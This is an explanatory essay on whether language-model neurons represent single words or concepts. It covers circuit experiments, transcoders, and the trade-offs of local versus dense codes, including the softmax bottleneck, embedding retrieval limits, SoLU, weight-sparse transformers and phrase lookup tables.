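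The connections between neurons were much less sparse. When the researchers removed weak connections among 1,000 candidate neurons, they still needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. That's roughly 100 per neuron for a task as simple as choosing between "is" and "are", which somewhat supports Hilton's point that labels leave out how neurons interact.

### From Dallas to Austin

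Arora and colleagues also asked a chat-tuned version of the same model for "the capital of the state containing Dallas". To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups.

| Group | Number of neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
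|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers chose the multiplier for each group.

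None of the 23 neurons is specific to one word in this question. The two "Dallas" neurons respond mainly to Houston or to Texas in general, so neither would pass the word test for "Dallas". "Capital" involves at least six neurons, and one of the "Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Each word's role in this computation seems to depend on a small group of neurons that also respond to other words. The remaining 234 neurons in the circuit have less meaningful descriptions, and some could be more specific.

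A single neuron can still have a large effect. The most important "say a capital" neuron has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By multiplying its activation by numbers from 0 to 2, the researchers could switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron corresponds to a reasoning step that applies to any state, so it fits the idea of one neuron per concept much better than one neuron per word.

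### What this answers

The capitals experiment counters the objection that single neurons have little causal effect, at least for some neurons in a newer model. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results, because the neurons that matter for a task may not be the ones with tidy descriptions.

Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and found clear cases of important neurons with unhelpful descriptions. One neuron's attribution was high almost only when the answer ended in 1. For a random pair of problems, one with an answer ending in 1 and one without, the first had the higher attribution 99.9% of the time. The neuron's automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron had high attribution for answers ending in 7, but its description was about years such as 2017 and 1797.

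So these labels are still open to the objection that descriptions are unreliable, even though they came from a newer method than OpenAI's. Tigges and colleagues answer more of that objection with their tests, but they tested different descriptions on another model, so their results don't show that the 2023 descriptions are reliable.

Huang and colleagues also suspected that important structure is spread over many neurons. A circuit of 200 neurons is consistent with that, though it implies that the structure is spread over far fewer neurons than a whole layer contains.

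### When a transcoder relearns the neurons

Another way to test whether neurons are natural units is to train a network whose units can differ from them. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP block using a few active features at a time. Much like a neuron, each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 openly available transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate, which are Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It defines a "neuron feature" as one whose two directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

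A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so the comparison first needs a single reading direction for each pole. Let g and u be the two numbers that the block computes for the neuron. When g is large, the activation is roughly g × u, and a small change to the input changes it along

u × (first set of weights) + g × (second set of weights)

When g is 3, this is three times the sum of the two sets if u is also 3, and three times the second set minus the first if u is −3. The positive and negative poles therefore read in different directions, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat them as separate units.

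Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but fired much more often than the others. In the second half of each model's layers, they made up 14 to 59% of active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of the neurons matched at least one feature in a transcoder with about 256,000 features. Increasing the number of features to a million produced no further matches.

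Neuron features also seemed to account for most of the similarity between the transcoder and the real block. The researchers compared how the outputs of the two responded to small changes in their inputs. In the same layer, the similarity was about 0.3 for all features together, about the same for neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the remaining features.

This is good evidence that neurons are units of the block's computation, because the transcoder found them without any instruction to. It's weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The block applies its nonlinear function to one neuron at a time, so a network that imitates it well will probably copy some neurons, whatever they respond to. In a separate test, a language model had to match new passages to the right neuron or transcoder feature. It did about as well for neurons as for features when it saw only the strongest activations,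 but noticeably worse for neurons when it saw the full range of activations.

Features other than neuron features can also be stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared in both. With one training method, most stable features were neuron features in all but the largest transcoders. With another, about 67,000 features were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other stable features are.

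### Phrases, colors and sums

Transcoder features were clearly better than single neurons at representing common two-word phrases. The researchers found the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, then checked whether each one activated most strongly on its phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, 76% of the features did, but almost none of the neurons. The neurons could still distinguish phrases such as "social security" from similar ones very accurately. In Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, 20% of the best neurons activated most strongly on their phrase.

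A model can represent a word with a small group of neurons instead of a single dedicated one. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. If the model has a unit for "red" in this layer, that unit is a direction across several neurons.

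Addition is a better test of cause and effect. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, an earlier study traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching them off cut accuracy from about 94% to 24%. A transcoder for the same layer had 63 features that closely matched these neurons and 24 that matched them less closely. Removing all 87 features reduced accuracy to 31%.

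Removing only the 63 close matches reduced accuracy to 75%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing both groups reduced accuracy to 30%, so the 24 may act as backups, like the two neurons for "barked", though Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that they are probably artifacts of training.

Their study has other important limits. It mainly covers strong activations, English text and models without a mixture of experts, and it uses automated rather than human ratings of what neurons mean. They also compared small changes, which isn't the same as switching features off. They switched features off only in particular cases, such as addition.

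### Where the plural is

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study subject-verb agreement, mainly in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. After "the men in the park", the model has to choose "are" at the position of "park", which is singular, so information about "men" has to reach that position.

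The researchers found features for plural nouns, for the plural subject of the main clause and for producing a plural verb. When they removed these features at a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. When they added them at a singular subject, it produced plural verbs. The corresponding features for singular nouns and verbs worked less well. The researchers found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

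They take this difference as evidence that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Suppose p is the strength of the plural feature, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 4p − 2. A plural subject with p = 1 gives 2, and a singular one with p = 0 gives −2. Removing the plural feature sets p to 0, so the model produces "is", but a singular subject has no feature to remove. If a model works this way, a search for its "singular" neuron could fail even though the model handles singular nouns perfectly.

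Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that only some of the features on plural nouns affected the verb, so the model doesn't use all of them for agreement.

The features they changed are directions, so the result doesn't establish that any single neuron controls number. But it fits well with the agreement circuit, because many neurons can write to the same direction. Suppose five neurons add 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to p. Switching off the strongest leaves p at 0.6 and the logit difference at 0.4, so the model still chooses "are", and someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Switching off the two strongest together leaves p at 0.4, and the model chooses "is".

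## What local and dense codes cost

Trained models seem to represent most words with several neurons that also have other functions, possibly because a dedicated neuron for every word would take too many resources. Arithmetic partly supports this explanation, but dense codes also have drawbacks. Researchers have built language models that are more local than usual, which gives some idea of the drawbacks of local codes in practice.

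### How many items a set of units can name

Suppose a unit is either on or off. With n units, a local code can represent n items. If exactly k units are on for each item, the number of possible patterns is "n choose k", or n!/(k!(n − k)!). If any pattern can stand for an item, the number is 2ⁿ. The following comparison uses GPT-2 XL's 50,257 tokens and 6,400 neurons per layer.

| Units on for each item | Items that 6,400 units can name | Units needed for 50,257 tokens |
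|---|---|---|
| One (local code) | 6,400 | 50,257 |
| Two | 20.5 million | 318 |
| Three | 43.7 billion | 69 |
| Any number | A number with 1,927 digits | 16 |

This comparison makes the local code look wasteful because it assumes that the units name only one item at a time. Sixteen on-off units have 65,536 states under any code. A binary code can use all of them to name single items, which leaves none for pairs. The local code names only 16 items, but its states cover every combination of them, so it can represent any five at once without confusion. If each item turns on two units, 16 units can name 120 items, but many different pairs of items then produce the same pattern, which is the superposition catastrophe again.

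Separate units let a model represent several things at once. The model gains little from this when the units represent tokens, because each position in a text has only one current token. It gains more when they represent properties such as "French", "plural" and "inside a quotation", which often occur together.

### Whether there are enough neurons

A single layer of GPT-2 XL has about one neuron for every eight tokens in the vocabulary, so no layer could give each token its own neuron. But the whole model has 307,200 neurons, or about six per token. Llama 3.1 8B has one neuron for every nine tokens in each layer, but more than three per token overall.

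The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't rule out one neuron per word. A model could spread these neurons over its layers, as OPT partly does with its token detectors. Neurons become scarce only when words need more than one each or when the model has other things to represent.

If GPT-2 XL had one neuron to detect each token in the input and another to promote it in the output, it would need 100,514 neurons for this. With two senses per token, and a detector and promoter for each sense, the number would double to 201,028, leaving about 106,000 neurons for everything else. If just one in 10,000 of the 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences had its own neuron, those sequences would take about 250,000 neurons.

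Names would need still more neurons, and many useful neurons don't stand for words. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that fires on numbers only when they count people, and another that seems to help the model read the columns of a plain-text table. They also found three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Near the output, one neuron fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell out "stragglers" token by token.

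Localists have not settled which senses, phrases and names should get their own units, and the exact shortage depends on that choice. But a scheme that covered all of them generously would run out of neurons.

Adding neurons is possible, but it takes more weights and computation. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, and ordinary hardware uses all 3,200 at every token, even when the neuron is inactive. A neuron for a word that occurs once in a million tokens would therefore require about 3.2 billion multiplications for each occurrence of the word. Giving every layer one neuron for each token in the vocabulary would raise the number of MLP weights to about 7.7 billion, five times as many as the whole model has now.

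### A residual stream with one coordinate per token

A more thorough local design would make the residual stream itself local, with one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 XL's stream would grow from 1,600 numbers to 50,257, about 31 times as many. The weight matrices would grow much faster, because a matrix that maps the stream to itself needs a weight for every pair of coordinates:

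1,600² = 2,560,000

50,257² ≈ 2,526,000,000

That is 987 times as many weights. Each layer has the equivalent of 12 such matrices, four in the attention block and eight in the MLP block. Over 48 layers, the total would rise from about 1.5 billion weights to about 1.45 trillion.

The increase is even larger for a model with a large vocabulary and a fairly narrow stream. The DeepSeek models in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) have a stream of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Using one coordinate per token would make a square matrix about 2,500 times as large.

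More weights also make it easier for a model to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason not to make the final vector as wide as the vocabulary. At the time, researchers had found that going beyond several hundred dimensions didn't help. Current models are much wider and train on far more text, so the useful width has grown, but it is still far smaller than the vocabulary.

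### What sparse computation would recover

These figures assume that the model multiplies every number by every weight. If most of the stream's coordinates were zero, the model could skip most of the multiplications. Suppose 25 of the 50,257 coordinates are nonzero. The model then needs only 25 rows of a square matrix, or about 1.3 million multiplications, half as many as GPT-2 XL needs for a dense matrix of 1,600 by 1,600. At the input, where only one coordinate is nonzero, the multiplication becomes a table lookup.

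Sparse activity saves multiplications but no storage, because any of the 50,257 rows might be needed next. Saving storage would also require most of the weights to be zero. If one weight in a thousand were nonzero, the matrix would have about 2.5 million nonzero weights, almost as many as the dense matrix, and each coordinate would connect to about 50 others.

In theory, this makes the local stream practical, but it would run inefficiently on current hardware. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. When the zeros are scattered, nearly every block contains a few nonzero weights, so the processor can't skip it. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose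 circuits, which can handle weights one at a time. At those peak speeds, 2.5 million scattered weights take about 16 times as long as 2.5 million weights in a block. The processor also has to store and read the position of each scattered weight.

Training is harder to speed up because each step must determine which weights should be nonzero, and the usual method does this by computing an update for every weight, including those currently at zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI expect better software to reduce these inefficiencies. They don't expect scattered weights ever to run as efficiently as dense ones, even on purpose-built chips, because the wiring that sends each weight to the right place takes up room that could hold more arithmetic circuits.

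A dense stream needs fewer weights because its vectors are narrow, and it also suits hardware that multiplies matrices in blocks. The hardware advantage isn't evidence of how language is best represented, and it would matter less in a brain, which doesn't multiply matrices that way.

### The rank limit on dense outputs

A dense vector has to produce a separate logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a narrow vector can't produce every possible combination of logits. Yang and colleagues call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

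A model with a four-word vocabulary and two-number vectors shows the problem. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "tea", (−1, 0) for "coffee", (0, 1) for "milk" and (0, −1) for "juice". If the final vector is (a, b), the logits are a, −a, b and −b. The model can make any one word almost certain. For example, a final vector of (10, 0) gives "tea" a probability of nearly 100%.

But it can't predict "tea" and "coffee" at 50% each. Their logits are equal only when a is 0, which makes both logits 0. "Milk" and "juice" would then both need logits far below 0, but their logits are b and −b, which can't both be negative. Moving "coffee" next to "tea" on the square would fix this pair but cause the same problem for another. A local vector with one number per word could represent the 50% split as (10, 10, 0, 0).

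For the general case, imagine a table with a row for every context, a column for every token and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. The rank of the table is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. The model's own table of logits is the product of two matrices, one with d numbers per context and one with d numbers per token, so its rank can't exceed d. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the probabilities, but this freedom can change the rank by at most 1. If A is the true table and

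d < rank(A) − 1

then the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context. More layers don't help, since *Sigsoftmax* (2018) traces the limit to the length of the vector that enters the output layer. For GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600, while the rank of the true table could be as high as 50,257.

Nobody knows the true rank, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues argue that it is high, because the likely next words depend on context in many subtle ways. For example, "Korea" often follows "North" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American history. Their argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are. A table of high rank may still be close to one of low rank, in which case a narrow vector would do almost as well.

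Their experiments replaced the single output distribution with a weighted average of several, each computed from its own vector. In the toy example, one vector can predict "tea" and another "coffee", and averaging the two sets of probabilities gives each of those words about 50%. Averaging the vectors themselves would not work, because (10, 0) and (−10, 0) average to (0, 0), which gives every word 25%.

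On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, the change reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. On a much larger dataset with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, perplexity fell by more than 5.6 points. The bottleneck seems to have mattered in models of that period, whose vectors had a few hundred numbers. Vectors of several thousand numbers should ease it, though vocabularies have grown too. The experiments also show that a model can ease the limit without a coordinate for every word, but it has to compute the output distribution several times.

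### Dense vectors and word matching in search

Search engines allow a more direct comparison between the two kinds of code. In dense retrieval, a model turns each document and each query into one vector, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. An older method, BM25, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. In effect, it represents each document as a vector with one coordinate per word in the vocabulary, most of them zero.

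Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit that resembles the softmax bottleneck. Suppose there are n documents, and for every set of k of them there should be a query that returns exactly that set. All vectors have length 1, and each relevant document has to outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

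d ≥ ln(n choose k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof bounds how many query vectors fit into the space. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times that of a small one, so at most that many queries fit. The vectors have to distinguish n choose k sets of documents, the same number as in the count of codes.

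With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, the lower bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, but the real requirements are higher than these bounds. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, compared with the formula's minimum of 4.

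They then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short texts about what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?" and has two correct answers. The best embedding models put at most about 20% of the correct texts among their first 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score.

The number of dimensions doesn't explain most of this failure. In a smaller version of the task with only the 46 relevant texts, vectors adjusted directly, rather than produced by a model, solved it in 12 dimensions, while real models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions still failed. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions, but the main difficulty seems to be that the models haven't learned to place texts so that arbitrary pairs are easy to retrieve. Training one of the models on similar examples barely helped.

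BM25 has the opposite weakness. When the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the smaller version fell by more than 89%, compared with about 39% for the dense Qwen3 embedding model, and it did worse than most of the dense models. BM25 gives each word its own coordinate, so it treats synonyms as no more alike than unrelated words. Dense vectors generalize through similarity, which helps with synonyms but hurts when the task depends on exactly which word occurred.

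A language model also uses dense vectors, but it avoids part of this problem because it has one for each token, instead of one for the whole document, and can compare them through attention. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 texts and the queries in a single prompt.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons more local by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP block. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each entry of the layer by its softmax value:

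SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The function makes large entries suppress smaller ones, turning (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that lies on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favor features that lie on single neurons.

The neurons looked clearer, but Elhage and colleagues report that the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, with larger models losing more. The superposition hypothesis predicts roughly this, since a network can represent fewer features if they can't share neurons. But the new function also changed the size of the activations, which can make training less effective for reasons unrelated to superposition, so the result doesn't prove the hypothesis.

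Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored the lost performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it also restored superposition. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so a pattern that SoLU has made very small can become large again. They checked this informally on a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations included many more unrelated words.

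"Softmax Linear Units" compares neurons from ordinary models with neurons from SoLU models that have an extra LayerNorm. Evaluators who didn't know which type of model a neuron came from spent a minute or two on each one. They counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%.

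The team later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron with clear strong activations can still have mixed weak ones. In the SoLU work, making strong activations clearer barely reduced performance, while an attempt to suppress shared neurons altogether reduced it by as much as losing a third to half of the model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues mainly restricted the connections rather than the activations. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few coordinates can't easily mix many concepts. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point, a much milder restriction.

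They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar prediction loss.

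The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer fires on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Deleting a task's circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damages performance on that task, so the model depends on it.

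These models also come close to directly testing one coordinate per word. In most of them, the stream had 2,048 coordinates and the vocabulary 2,048 tokens, so each token could have had its own coordinate. But in the circuits the researchers traced, the token for an opening bracket writes to three coordinates, and the quotation-mark neuron responds to two different tokens because they serve the same purpose. Even with room for one unit per word and strong pressure toward simple connections, the model learned units for roles in the code. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers traced just three circuits by hand and chose them for their apparent simplicity.

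One part of the model does treat each token separately. It is a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens, included so that the sparse weights don't have to memorize which token tends to follow which. The table has about 4.2 million entries for 2,048 tokens, and would have 2.5 billion for GPT-2 XL's vocabulary.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models, though easier to understand, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of that gap comes from hardware and immature training methods rather than from the local code itself. They still think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

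In the harder tasks, weight-sparse models still spread concepts over several units that also had other functions, though much less than dense models did. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers can identify what a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights mean individually, which is not true of the dense models it examined.

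### Looking phrases up in a table

SoLU and weight sparsity are both meant to make the computation more local. Engram, Cheng and colleagues' memory module, leaves the computation dense and makes only the address local. Ordinary token embeddings work the same way, and Engram extends the idea from single tokens to phrases of two or three tokens.

A transformer normally has to assemble the meaning of a phrase over several layers, whereas a table lookup could supply it in one step. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the position of "Wales", the first layers represented a country, the next ones a title, and only the sixth layer represented Diana herself.

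A table with a row for every phrase would be far too large. Engram first merges variants of a token, such as capitalized and lowercase versions, which shrinks the 128,000-token vocabulary by 23%. The remaining tokens can still form about 9.7 billion two-token phrases. With 1,280 numbers for each phrase, the table would hold more than 12 trillion numbers.

Engram therefore uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each phrase into a row number in a much smaller table. Different phrases can get the same row, so the module uses eight tables for each phrase length and joins the rows it finds. Suppose there were two tables, each with 1,000 rows. "New York" might get rows 17 and 530, while "red tape" gets rows 17 and 212. They share row 17 in the first table, but their combined vectors still differ. Two phrases chosen at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing both rows.

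The address is local in the sense that it depends only on the words, and similar phrases get unrelated rows. Strictly speaking, though, hashing makes it a sparse distributed code, because each phrase uses several rows and several phrases share each row.

The retrieved vector is the same in every context, which can be a problem when a phrase is ambiguous. The entry for "hot dog" is useful in a recipe but misleading in a story about an overheated dog. Before adding the entry to the stream, Engram compares it with the current stream vector and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the entry doesn't fit the context. This step needs the dense stream vector because the phrase alone doesn't show which meaning is right.

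DeepSeek's researchers tested the module against a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters (26.7 billion), training text and computation per token. They removed 17 of that model's 72 selectable experts and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for the module's memory. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and the score on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 50.9 to 55.9. In a test of finding several facts in a long text, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 97%.

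The gain in reasoning is more surprising than the gain in knowledge. The researchers attribute it to lookup freeing the early layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of the new model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the old one. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the comparison is fair because the models were matched in parameters and computation.

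A larger table needs more storage but no more arithmetic, because the model fetches the same number of rows for each token. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) calls this pattern "storage-intensive yet compute-sparse". The tokens alone determine which rows the model needs, so it can fetch them in advance from cheaper, slower memory. In DeepSeek's test, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters outside the graphics processor slowed the model by less than 3%. Each row is a continuous block of numbers, so looking it up avoids the problem that makes scattered weights slow.

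Lookup can replace only part of a model. At a fixed total size, prediction improved most when the lookup table got about 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at any given token. With about 60%, the model did no better than one without a table, and with more than that it did worse. A table can store what usually follows from a fixed phrase, but the model still has to compute whatever depends on the rest of the text.
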